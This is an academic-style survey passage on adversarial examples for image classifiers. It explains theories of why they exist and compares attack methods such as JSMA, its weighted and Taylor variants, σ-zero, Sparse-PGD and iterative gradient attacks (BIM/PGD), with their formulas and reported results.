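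Interpolation makes neighbouring pixels, and the weights on them, nearly identical, so the score and the shift grow together. The test shows that extra pixels alone don't make a classifier more fragile, but it doesn't cover images whose extra pixels carry new detail. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, for many standard architectures with random initial weights, the L1 norm of the input gradient grows as the square root of the number of inputs. This norm sets the first-order gain of FGSM. In their experiments, vulnerability still increased with input dimension after training.

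Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would then find the image ambiguous too. Goodfellow and colleagues claim that linear models can have adversarial examples if they have enough inputs, and that linear behaviour in high dimensions is sufficient to cause them. This problem is a counterexample to the second claim but is consistent with the first.

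Tanay and Griffin also question the evidence from linear models on MNIST. The perturbation that fools a linear classifier of 3s and 7s is plainly visible and looks roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas the one that fools GoogLeNet is invisible and looks like noise. The two may therefore have different causes.

One proposed alternative to the linear explanation is that the decision boundary lies close to the data because it is tilted. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so a classifier can tilt its boundary along a direction of low variation without making more mistakes on real images. For example, suppose one feature, $x_1$, is 1 in class A and −1 in class B, while a second, $x_2$, varies only between −0.01 and 0.01 in both classes. The score $x_1$ separates the classes, and the point $(1, 0)$ is 1 away from the boundary. The score $x_1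 + 50x_2$ also separates them, since it is at least 0.5 in class A and at most −0.5 in class B, but its boundary is only 0.02 away from the same point.

The tilted model is just as linear as the upright one and has the same number of inputs, so neither linearity nor the number of inputs explains the difference. Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt as the angle between a classifier's weights and the line joining the average images of the two classes, which is about 89 degrees here. In their experiments, stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights) reduced the tilt, and they attribute the strongest adversarial examples to overfitting. They worked out the mathematics only for linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later extended the idea to deep networks with the conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt.

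### Features that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the fragile directions carry real information about the class. They define a feature as any function $f$ from inputs to numbers, and label the two classes $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is useful if $y f(x)$ is positive on average, and robust if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each input. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will learn from useful features that are not robust.

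For a linear feature $f(x) = w \cdot x$ and an L-infinity limit, the worst perturbation is the FGSM step, which lowers the feature's average value by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Suppose each of 784 inputs is 0.1 in class A and −0.1 in class B, plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One input alone predicts the class correctly only 54% of the time. The sum of all the inputs divided by 28 averages 2.8 in class A and −2.8 in class B, with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign is right 99.7% of the time. An attacker who shifts every input by 0.2 toward the other class, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, reverses the averages and makes the sign wrong 99.7% of the time. With only 50 inputs, the same shift would also reverse the averages, but the classifier would have been right only 76% of the time before the attack, so in this example the extra inputs make a fragile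 signal accurate enough to be worth learning.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on real images from CIFAR-10. They added a small perturbation to each training image so that an ordinary network predicted a new target class, then relabelled the image as that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with a picture of a dog labelled "cat", for example. A new network trained on these images achieved good accuracy on unaltered photographs with their correct labels, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also help to identify real cats.

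In one version of the experiment, the target class was random. In another, it followed a fixed rule, so that the target for every dog was cat, for instance. The fixed rule is a harder test, because a network that learned from the visible dogs would then call real dogs cats. The network still learned enough from the perturbations to classify ordinary images.

They also built a training set meant to contain only robust features. For each image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded as it did to the original. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy both on clean images and under attack. When they used an ordinary network to make the images instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of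 Induction* (2020) reports that sceptical research groups tried to rebut these findings in the journal *Distill* but instead replicated and extended them.

The experiments show that fragile features exist and that networks use them, but not that every adversarial example depends on them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Nakkiran's adversarial examples, which cannot teach a new network to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights.

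Montanari and Wu (2022) observe in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* that fragile features and linearity are compatible. Linearity explains how a small step can have a large effect, and fragile features explain why training produces weights that point in such directions. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) combine the two in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, using a linear classifier whose inputs fall into blocks that differ in usefulness and robustness. They find that adversarial training can protect some directions without reducing accuracy, but protecting others makes the classifier less accurate on clean inputs.

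### Proofs for networks with random weights

Some theorems show that adversarial examples must exist, but not why they are easy to find. On a high-dimensional sphere, for example, any boundary that splits the points into two sizeable classes passes close to most of them. Montanari and Wu note that this result doesn't explain the success of FGSM. The result also applies to every classifier, whereas Daniely and Schacham are more interested in tasks that some classifier can solve robustly, since people evidently can.

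Daniely and Schacham instead proved a result about networks with random weights. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, then showed that one step is enough in the two-layer case. Their network has $d$ inputs and one layer of $k$ hidden units, and the sign of its output $f(x)$ gives the class. The input weights have variance $1/d$, and each hidden unit's contribution is added or subtracted at random. They scale the input to length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical feature has a size of about 1. For large $d$, the argument runs as follows:

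1. The output is of order 1, because the contributions of the hidden units mostly cancel.
2. The gradient also has a length of order 1, so a short step of length $t$ against it lowers the output by roughly $t$.
3. The gradient hardly changes as long as the input moves much less than $\sqrt{d}$, so the estimate in step 2 also holds for longer moves.
4. A step of some constant length therefore changes the sign of the output.

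The input has length $\sqrt{d}$, so the perturbation is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. With 784 inputs, a step of length 1 is 3.6% of the input's length. Most of the proof concerns the third point. This point is harder to prove for ReLU networks because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, but a short move switches only a small fraction of the units. Bubeck and colleagues also show that in the ReLU case, a single direction that doesn't depend on the input can replace the gradient.

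In simulations to check this result, a step along the gradient changed the sign of the network's output in all 10,000 cases when the network had more than about 50 inputs and 50 hidden units. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, although deeper ones needed more inputs and units.

Later proofs relaxed the conditions. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) covered deeper networks. Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width by proving only that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, rather than in every direction around the input. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extended the single-step result to convolutional networks, which are standard for images.

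| Proof | Random network | Condition on layer widths | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | Each layer a vanishing fraction of the one before | Continuous descent |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, ReLU or smooth | Less than exponential in $d$; for ReLU, also somewhat more than $d$ | One step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth | Narrowest layer not too small compared with the widest | One step |
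| Montanari and Wu | Two or more layers, almost any activation | No upper limit | One step |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth activations, fixed depth | Limited growth from layer to layer | One step |

Unlike the others, Daniely and Schacham's proof requires the gradient to stay large but lets its direction change. Their attacker therefore follows the gradient continuously, which in practice means taking many tiny steps. The single-step proofs all depend on some form of near-linearity, and Bubeck and colleagues describe theirs as a theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis. The 2026 proof supports the same explanation because it bounds how much the gradient can change near the input. Daniely and Mehalel also note that even a random linear classifier needs a perturbation of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, so these networks are about as fragile as one.

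However, this holds only for networks of limited depth. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the number of layers grows as a power of $d$, a random ReLU network can compute an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples.

### From random to trained networks

A network with random weights hasn't learned any features from data, so fragile features can't explain why one step changes its output. But it also has no correct answers, and in these theorems an "adversarial example" is just a nearby input that flips the sign of the output. Training changes the weights, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Trained networks need not always do so, since adversarial training can produce ones that resist a single step.

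Montanari and Wu describe a 2022 theorem by Vardi and colleagues that does cover trained networks. It applies to two-layer ReLU networks that classify every training example correctly by the end of training. Such networks are not robust if the number of training examples is at most about $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. The full MNIST training set does not meet this condition, because it has 60,000 images and $\sqrt{d}$ is 28.

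In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham also trained networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, to separate even from odd MNIST digits. They scaled each image to length 28. For most of the 1,000 images they tried, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original. This roughly matches their theory, which predicts distances of order 1, apart from logarithmic factors, although these networks don't meet the theorem's condition that every layer be much narrower than the one before. But the attack used repeated steps, so the experiment doesn't show that a single step would have been enough.

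## How does the Jacobian saliency map attack choose which inputs to change?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes almost every pixel slightly. An attacker who wants a small L0 size, or who can only add whole keywords to a PDF file, has to pick a few features and change them a lot. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which ranks the features using the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input feature. Like FGSM, it requires white-box access.

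### Scoring each feature

For 784 pixels and ten classes, the Jacobian has 7,840 entries. Papernot and colleagues call it the forward derivative because they compute it by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the input to the output. The loss gradient in FGSM combines the effects on all the classes into one number per pixel. The Jacobian keeps these effects separate, so the attacker can see how a pixel affects the target class and how it affects the others.

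A toy network in the paper shows how an attacker can use derivatives to find where a small change to an input will have a large effect on the output. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, with all values rounded to the nearest whole number. Its output is 0.11 at (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43). The second input rounds to 0 in both cases, so both outputs should round to 0, but the second rounds to 1. The derivative with respect to the second input peaks sharply near these points and is small wherever either input is close to 0.

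JSMA is a targeted attack. To make the network choose class $t$, the attacker wants changes that raise the output for $t$ and lower the outputs for the other classes. For each feature $i$, let

$$a_i = \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad b_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i},$$

where $Z$ stands for the logits. A saliency map was originally a picture of how strongly each pixel influences a network's output. Papernot and colleagues turned it into a score for the attacker. The map for increasing a feature is

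$$S^{+}_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i < 0 \text{ or } b_i > 0, \\ a_i \, |b_i| & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the map for decreasing a feature reverses both signs:

$$S^{-}_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i > 0 \text{ or } b_i < 0, \\ |a_i| \, b_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The table applies both maps to four invented pixels.

| Pixel | Effect on target, $a$ | Effect on the others, $b$ | $S^{+}$ | $S^{-}$ |
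|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −4 | 12 | 0 |
| B | 6 | −1 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −2 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Pixel A scores higher than pixel B because the score is a product, which favours pixels that are reasonably effective at both raising the target and lowering the total for the other classes. Pixel C raises the target most, but it scores zero because it also raises the total for the other classes. Pixel D is useful only if the attacker darkens it.

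In its basic form, the attack repeats these steps:

1. Compute the derivatives at the current image.
2. Score every feature that is still available.
3. Change the feature with the highest score by a fixed amount $\theta$.
4. Remove the feature from the list if it has reached the end of its range.
5. Stop if the network now outputs $t$, if the number of changed features has reached the limit, or if no features are left.

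The attacker recomputes the derivatives each time because the network is nonlinear, so changing one pixel alters the derivatives for the others. In their main experiments, Papernot and colleagues set $\theta$ to +1 on the 0–1 scale, so each chosen pixel goes straight to full intensity and leaves the list. The search is greedy, meaning the attacker makes the change that looks best at each step and never undoes it. It is also rather crude, because the attacker uses a derivative, which describes the effect of a very small change, to predict the effect of the largest possible one.

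### Why the attacker changes two pixels at a time

Very few pixels pass both sign tests on their own, so Papernot and colleagues search for the best pair instead. In their example, one pixel has a target derivative of 5, but its derivatives for the other classes sum to 0.1. A second pixel has a target derivative of −0.5, and its derivatives for the other classes sum to −6. Each scores zero alone, because the first fails the test on the other classes and the second fails the test on the target. If the attacker brightens both, the effects add up to $5 - 0.5 = 4.5$ for the target and $0.1 - 6 = -5.9$ for the others, so the pair passes both tests and scores $4.5 \times 5.9 = 26.55$.

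The attacker therefore looks for the pair $(p, q)$ that maximises

$$-(a_p + a_q)(b_p + b_q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_p + a_q > 0, \quad b_p + b_q < 0.$$

Larger groups would give the attacker still more freedom, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the group.

### Logits or probabilities?

The paper defines its maps using the network's outputs, which for a classifier are probabilities, but its experiments use the logits, the ten values that the network computes just before the softmax. Probabilities sum to 1, so a pixel change that raises the target's probability $F_t$ lowers the other classes' combined probability, $1 - F_t$, by the same amount. That makes $b_i$ equal to $-a_i$ and the score equal to $a_i^2$, so the factor for the other classes adds no information. The best pair would be the two pixels with the largest $a_i$, which can be found without searching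 over pairs. Logits have no fixed sum, so $a_i$ and $b_i$ can vary separately.

Papernot and colleagues give a different reason for using logits. They write that the softmax produces extreme derivatives, which make the map less accurate, and that they got better results without it. Later comparisons are mixed. Carlini and Wagner tested both versions, which they call JSMA-Z (logits) and JSMA-F (probabilities), with random targets. On MNIST, JSMA-Z changed 56 inputs on average and JSMA-F changed 45, but on CIFAR-10, JSMA-Z changed 58 and JSMA-F changed 110.

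Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, found that the attack needed far fewer changes when it used probabilities instead of logits. With the easiest target for each image, the probability version needed 17.9 changes on MNIST and 15.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 52.0 and 42.2 for the logit version. They had trained these networks on another network's output probabilities instead of ordinary labels, but say this made little difference to the attacks. The original choice of logits is therefore not clearly better, at least for an ordinary network and an attacker who wants to change as few pixels as possible.

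### The experiment on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues attacked LeNet, an early convolutional network, trained to 99.41% accuracy on the MNIST test set. They took one image of each digit and tried to make the network classify it as each of the other nine. With no limit on the number of changes, all 90 attempts succeeded. The easiest required changing 0.26% of the pixels, a single pair, and the hardest required changing 13.78%.

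Papernot and colleagues then took 30,000 images and tried to make the network misclassify each one as each of the nine wrong classes, a total of 270,000 attempts. They let the attack change at most 14.5% of the pixels, having found that a higher limit hardly improved the success rate. The network chose the target class in 97.10% of attempts. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784, and the average including failures was 4.44%. Each altered image took less than a second to produce.

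The success rate depends heavily on the network, even when test accuracy is similar. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) used the same limit on a LeNet they had trained, which had 99.49% test accuracy. JSMA succeeded in 87.34% of attempts on the test images, compared with 96.7% on another of their networks, which had 98.94% accuracy.

Darkening pixels works less well than brightening them. In 9,000 attempts with the decreasing map, Papernot and colleagues reached the target class 64.7% of the time, and the successful attempts changed 3.62% of the pixels on average. They suggest that darkening pixels leaves the network less information to recognise any digit with. A simpler reason may be that most of an MNIST image is already black, so the attacker has few pixels to darken.

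With the increasing map, 1 and 7 were the hardest classes to reach, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. Images of 1, 7 and 9 were the easiest to start from, and images of 0, 2 and 8 were harder. An attacker who can only add ink would struggle to turn a 0 into a 1, which would explain some of this pattern. Papernot and colleagues also tracked the class probabilities during the attacks. In the hard cases, the attacker had to change more pixels than usual to move the image out of its original class, but about the usual number to move it from there to the target. They link this to the network being more confident about some digits than others.

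In another test, Papernot and colleagues started from an entirely black image and ran the attack once for each class. The images produced for 0, 2, 3 and 5 resembled those digits, which they took as a sign that the maps find features relevant to each class. Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with a stronger L0 attack of their own, and none of the resulting images was recognisable as a digit. A network evidently doesn't need a recognisable digit to assign the class, so JSMA had probably changed more pixels than it needed to.

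Papernot and colleagues also added 18,000 adversarial examples to the training set and trained a new network. Attacks on it succeeded 7.2% less often and changed 37.5% more pixels on average. Combey and colleagues used a similar defence with 20,000 examples made by JSMA, and the attack's success rate fell from 87.34% to 77.94%. Both defences made the attack harder, but most attempts still succeeded.

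### Few changes, but strong ones

An image with 32 altered pixels is not necessarily close to the original. The attack sets each chosen pixel to full intensity, which covers the altered digits in bright specks. Turning 32 black pixels white gives a perturbation with an L2 size of $\sqrt{32}$, or about 5.7, compared with at most 7.0 for FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.25$. These sizes are fairly close, although the saliency map attack changes 4% of the pixels and FGSM can change all of them.

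Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to test whether people could still read the altered digits. The participants said whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. They correctly identified 95.3% of unaltered digits, about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed (112 of 784), and 71% of those with more pixels changed. The main experiment's 14.5% limit also works out at 112 pixels, because the attacker changes pixels in pairs, so even its most heavily altered images stayed within the range that people read well.

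Papernot and colleagues conclude that people cannot perceive the perturbation. Their study doesn't support this, because it measured whether the digits remained legible. A participant who saw a 3 covered in white specks would still have answered "3". A person who compared the images, or knew what clean digits look like, could probably have picked out the altered ones. A simple program could too, because the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in the adversarial images than in the originals. Papernot and colleagues report this, but see no reason to assume that the check would be reliable elsewhere.

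The researchers also varied the strength of the pixel changes. People read the altered digits as well as the originals when pixels changed by no more than 0.7, but their accuracy fell to about 90% at full strength. The main experiment still used full strength because weaker changes required altering more pixels.

### What each step costs

Computing the derivatives takes only two backward passes, however many classes there are. The map uses only the sum $b_i$ of the entries for the other classes, and the sum of the derivatives is the derivative of the sum. The attacker can therefore backpropagate once from $Z_t$, which gives every $a_i$, and once from $\sum_j Z_j$, the total of all the logits. Subtracting each $a_i$ from the corresponding result of the second pass gives $b_i$. Carlini and Wagner write the map in this form. Backpropagating the whole Jacobian would take one pass per class.

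The attack requires a lot of computation because it searches over pairs of inputs. An MNIST digit has $784 \times 783 / 2 = 306{,}936$ pairs of pixels, and the attacker must score every available pair at every step. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, the input size for the Inception v3 network, has 268,203 inputs and about 36 billion pairs. Doubling the width and height of an image multiplies the number of inputs by 4 and the number of pairs by about 16.

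Carlini and Wagner made the CleverHans library's implementation of JSMA 50 times faster and still could not run it on ImageNet. They estimated that each step would take $2^{36}$ (roughly 69 billion) operations, which counts each pair of inputs twice. They report that the success rate "falls off dramatically" without the pair search, and they list both versions of JSMA as failing on every ImageNet image. The objection about computation applies only to the logit version. For the probability version, the attacker can find the best pair by sorting the derivatives, although Carlini and Wagner don't report trying this.

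### Variants of the map

Several later attacks keep the greedy search but change the score. Wiyatno and Xu wanted to free the attacker from choosing a target class and from deciding whether to brighten or darken pixels. In their non-targeted version, the attacker lowers the score of the correct class and accepts any wrong answer. In Maximal JSMA, the attacker scores every pair of pixels for every class and in both directions at each step, then makes the highest-scoring change. The attacker also records earlier changes to avoid alternately brightening and darkening the same pixel. Because the target can change at every step, the attacker needs the full Jacobian rather than just two gradients.

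On the networks described above, Maximal JSMA needed 14.1 changes on MNIST, compared with 17.9 for ordinary JSMA aimed at the easiest class. On CIFAR-10 it did slightly worse, needing 19.1 changes against 15.5. But ordinary JSMA has to try all nine classes to find the easiest one, so Maximal JSMA saves work even when it changes more pixels. Wiyatno and Xu also tried steps of 0.1 and allowed no pixel to change by more than 0.5. On their standard MNIST network, this made the changes fainter but more numerous: the L2 size fell from 3.04 to 1.71, while the number of changed pixels rose from 14.9 to 31.5.

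Combey and colleagues tried to fix a flaw in the logit version of the attack, which gives every class the same weight. Carlini and Wagner had described the problem. If changing a pixel raises the target class's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15, the attack does not choose that pixel, even though the least likely class has no real chance of being predicted.

The saliency map can also give a positive score to a pixel that makes the target class less likely. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.49, its main rival 0.50 and a third class 0.01, and that brightening a pixel changes their logits at rates of +1, +3 and −5. The rates for the other two classes add up to −2, so the pixel passes both tests and scores 2. But brightening it slightly would lower the target's probability, because the rival's logit rises faster than the target's and the third class has little effect.

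Weighted JSMA multiplies each of the other classes' derivatives by that class's current probability. The effect on the others becomes

$$b_i = \sum_{j \neq t} F_j \frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

The weights come from the derivative of the target's log-probability,

$$\frac{\partial \log F_t}{\partial x_i} = (1 - F_t)\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{j \neq t} F_j \frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

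When the first term is positive and the sum is negative, the target's probability must rise. For the misleading pixel, the weighted sum is $0.50 \times 3 - 0.01 \times 5 = 1.45$, so the pixel now scores zero. If the unlikely class has a probability of 0.01 and the rival's logit does not change, Carlini and Wagner's pixel still fails the test, but by 0.15 instead of 15. The attacker can therefore easily find a partner pixel that makes up the difference.

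Taylor JSMA adds a second correction. Combey and colleagues also multiply each derivative by the distance the pixel can still move, because a pixel at 0.95 can rise by only 0.05, however steep its derivative. This suits JSMA, which moves each chosen pixel all the way to its limit.

Both corrections improved the attack. On MNIST test images, the success rate rose from 87.34% for JSMA to 96.98% for the weighted version and 98.68% for the Taylor version, and the average number of changed pixels fell from 44.6 to 38.1 and 35.5. On CIFAR-10, the success rates were 84.91%, 94.99% and 96.96%, in the same order. The corrections add only a few multiplications per step, and the attacker needs fewer steps. Attacking 1,000 digits one at a time took 3,964 seconds with JSMA and 2,797 seconds with Taylor JSMA.

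Combey and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 road sign images from a German dataset with 43 classes. Their table includes Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack for comparison.

| Untargeted attack | Success rate | Average changes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 91.35% | 20.7 | 60 minutes |
| Weighted JSMA | 95.31% | 17.6 | 13 minutes |
| Taylor JSMA | 96.87% | 15.9 | 11 minutes |
| Maximal JSMA | 98.44% | 19.0 | 2.1 hours |
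| Maximal weighted JSMA | 99.37% | 15.5 | 1.8 hours |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 97.81% | 13.6 | 72 hours |

### Starting from every pixel instead of none

Carlini and Wagner reversed JSMA's search, which starts with no changed pixels and adds to them. Their attack starts with every pixel allowed to change and gradually shrinks that set. In each round, it finds an adversarial example with a small L2 perturbation using only the allowed pixels. It then estimates how much each pixel contributed by multiplying the pixel's change by the gradient of the attack objective, and permanently resets the least useful pixel to its original value. The attack stops when it can no longer find an adversarial example with the remaining pixels. Ranking pixels only by the size of their change was simpler but led to 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

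This attack can use intermediate values and revise every remaining change at each round, so an early mistake matters less than in JSMA. For random targets, it changed 16 inputs on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, compared with 45 and 58 for the better version of JSMA on each dataset. On ImageNet, it reached a random target class every time, changing 410 pixels on average. It needed 48 when any wrong class counted as success.

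Carlini and Wagner's attack is slower than JSMA, though estimates of the difference vary. Carlini and Wagner say their attack takes 2 to 10 times as long as their optimised JSMA. Combey and colleagues found that it took about an hour and a half to aim one CIFAR-10 image at all nine wrong classes, compared with 100 seconds for their own JSMA variants, a factor of 54. Hardware and code affect such timings a good deal.

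### Current L0 attacks

Newer methods try to change few pixels while still running quickly. This is difficult because the number of changed pixels is a whole number, so it has no useful gradient. The set of allowed perturbations is also hard to search, because the average of two allowed perturbations may not be allowed. For example, if the limit is one pixel and two perturbations each change a different pixel, their average changes two. Methods that take a gradient step and then return to the allowed set therefore tend to get stuck.

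*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) splits the perturbation into two parts, $r = p \odot m$, where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask $m$ is 1 for each pixel that changes and 0 for the rest, and $p$ holds the amounts. The attacker updates $p$ with signed gradient steps, as in FGSM. Since a mask of zeros and ones can't change gradually, the attacker keeps a continuous score for each pixel, adjusts the scores by gradient ascent, and sets the mask to 1 for the $k$ pixels with the highest scores, where $k$ is the number allowed to change. Small adjustments often leave the top $k$ unchanged, so the attacker draws new random scores if the mask stays the same for three steps in a row. Unlike in JSMA, a pixel can leave the selection and come back.

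Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count itself with a smooth approximation:

$$\|r\|_0 \approx \sum_i \frac{r_i^2}{r_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001.$$

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 of a pixel, while a change of 0.01 counts as only 0.09. Because the sum of these values is differentiable, the attacker can minimise it together with a term that penalises the correct label. This alone produces tiny changes to every feature, so after each step the attacker resets to zero every change smaller than a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the image fools the network and falls otherwise. The method needs one gradient per step and doesn't search over pairs of features.

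Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with more than ten other attacks, but not with JSMA. The attack most similar to JSMA in their comparison is the Voting Folded Gaussian Attack (VFGA), which also searches for a small set of inputs to change but adds random noise to them. The table gives the median number of changes and the average time per image for untargeted attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and on an ordinary ImageNet network. The Fast Minimum Norm attack (FMN) and the Brendel and Bethge attack (BB) are general methods with L0 versions. In this comparison, BB starts from an image that the network already misclassifies.

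| Attack | CIFAR-10: changes | CIFAR-10: seconds | ImageNet: changes | ImageNet: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFGA | 24 | 0.59 | 14 | 1.22 |
| FMN | 26 | 0.59 | 12 | 0.73 |
| BB | 16 | 4.68 | 7 | 231.67 |
| σ-zero | 11 | 0.73 | 5 | 1.18 |

In a separate test with a fixed limit on the number of changes, σ-zero had a higher success rate than Sparse-PGD and two other attacks in 17 of 18 settings. With 24 changes allowed on the same CIFAR-10 network, σ-zero succeeded on 77.1% of images and Sparse-PGD on 66.4%. With 100 allowed on the ImageNet network, σ-zero succeeded on 99.7% and Sparse-PGD on 95.4%. Cinà and colleagues say σ-zero also outperformed other L0 attacks in AttackBench, a benchmark of more than 100 gradient-based attacks.

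Part of its lead over Sparse-PGD may come from how they counted changes. Their tests treated each of a pixel's three colour values as a separate feature, whereas Zhong and Liu designed Sparse-PGD to choose whole pixels and count each changed pixel once, however many of its colours change. None of these figures is directly comparable with JSMA's 32 pixels, because JSMA had to produce a chosen class, while any wrong class counted as a success for the other attacks.

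## What do repeated gradient steps gain over a single step?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once, at the original image, and then changes every pixel by the full allowed amount. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so a pixel change that lowers the correct class's score at the start of the step may raise it by the end. An attacker who takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one can correct such mistakes.

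An invented score for two pixels shows the problem. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the changes to the pixels, and let the network give the right answer as long as

$$s = 0.25 - r_1 - 0.5\,r_2 + 8\,r_1 r_2$$

is positive. Brightening either pixel alone lowers the score, but the last term raises it when both get brighter together. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, FGSM brightens both pixels by 0.2. The linear approximation predicts a score of −0.05, but the real score is 0.27, which is higher than before the attack. The table follows an attacker who takes steps of 0.1 instead.

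| Step | Change to the pixels | Derivatives at that point | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (−1, −0.5) | 0.25 |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.1) | (−0.2, 0.3) | 0.18 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0) | (−1, 1.1) | 0.05 |
| 3 | (0.2, −0.1) | (−1.8, 1.1) | −0.06 |
| 4 | (0.2, −0.2) | (−2.6, 1.1) | −0.17 |

After the first step, the derivative for the second pixel has changed sign, so the attacker starts to darken that pixel. The label changes at the third step.

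### Small signed steps

Kurakin and colleagues introduced this procedure as the basic iterative method (BIM). It repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size $\alpha$:

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_k, y))\big), \qquad x_0 = x.$$

The clipping function keeps each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value and within the valid range. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the target class and subtracts the step.

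The clipping has to apply to the total change. Carlini and Wagner describe this method correctly in words, but their printed formula clips each step separately. A step of size $\alpha$ is already smaller than $\epsilon$, so that clipping would do nothing and the perturbation could keep growing.

Carlini and Wagner also measured the benefit of repetition. For each image they looked for the smallest $\epsilon$ at which each method reached a randomly chosen target class, with $\alpha$ fixed at 1/256. The sizes in the table are averages over the successful attacks.

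| Data | FGSM: success | FGSM: $\epsilon$ | Repeated steps: success | Repeated steps: $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 42% | 0.26 | 100% | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51% | 0.029 | 100% | 0.014 |
| ImageNet | 2% | 0.064 | 99% | 0.01 |

FGSM often failed at every $\epsilon$, so a larger $\epsilon$ could not make up for the bad direction. On ImageNet, however, both methods always succeeded when any wrong class counted as a success, with an average $\epsilon$ of 0.004, or about one grey level. A single step can often cause a misclassification but rarely produces a chosen wrong class.

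Repeated steps can also make the perturbation more fragile. Kurakin and colleagues photographed adversarial images with a phone camera and gave the photographs to an Inception network. Many still fooled it, but the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that FGSM images withstood being photographed better than those made with repeated steps. A plausible reason is that small steps fit the perturbation closely to exact pixel values, which a camera doesn't preserve.

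### Random starts and the claim about first-order attacks

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) describes projected gradient descent (PGD) as identical to BIM except that the attacker first moves the image to a random point within the allowed region. "Projection" means returning the image to the nearest allowed point. Under an L-infinity limit this is the clipping above, and under an L2 limit the attacker shortens the perturbation to length $\epsilon$. The loss has many local peaks, so different starting points can lead to different results, and the attacker can try several and keep the best result.

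In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each example until the loss stopped rising. The final losses were close together. From this they argued that a network that resists PGD should resist every first-order attack, meaning any attack that uses only gradients. Points with higher loss may exist, but if 100,000 runs don't find them, another gradient method probably won't either. They added that nearly all optimisation in machine learning relies on first-order methods, so PGD represents the attacks that people can run in practice.

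This conclusion is inferred from experiments and has not been proved, and it applies only to attacks that maximise the same loss. A gradient-based attack that maximises a different function can succeed on images where PGD fails, even if PGD has nearly maximised the cross-entropy.

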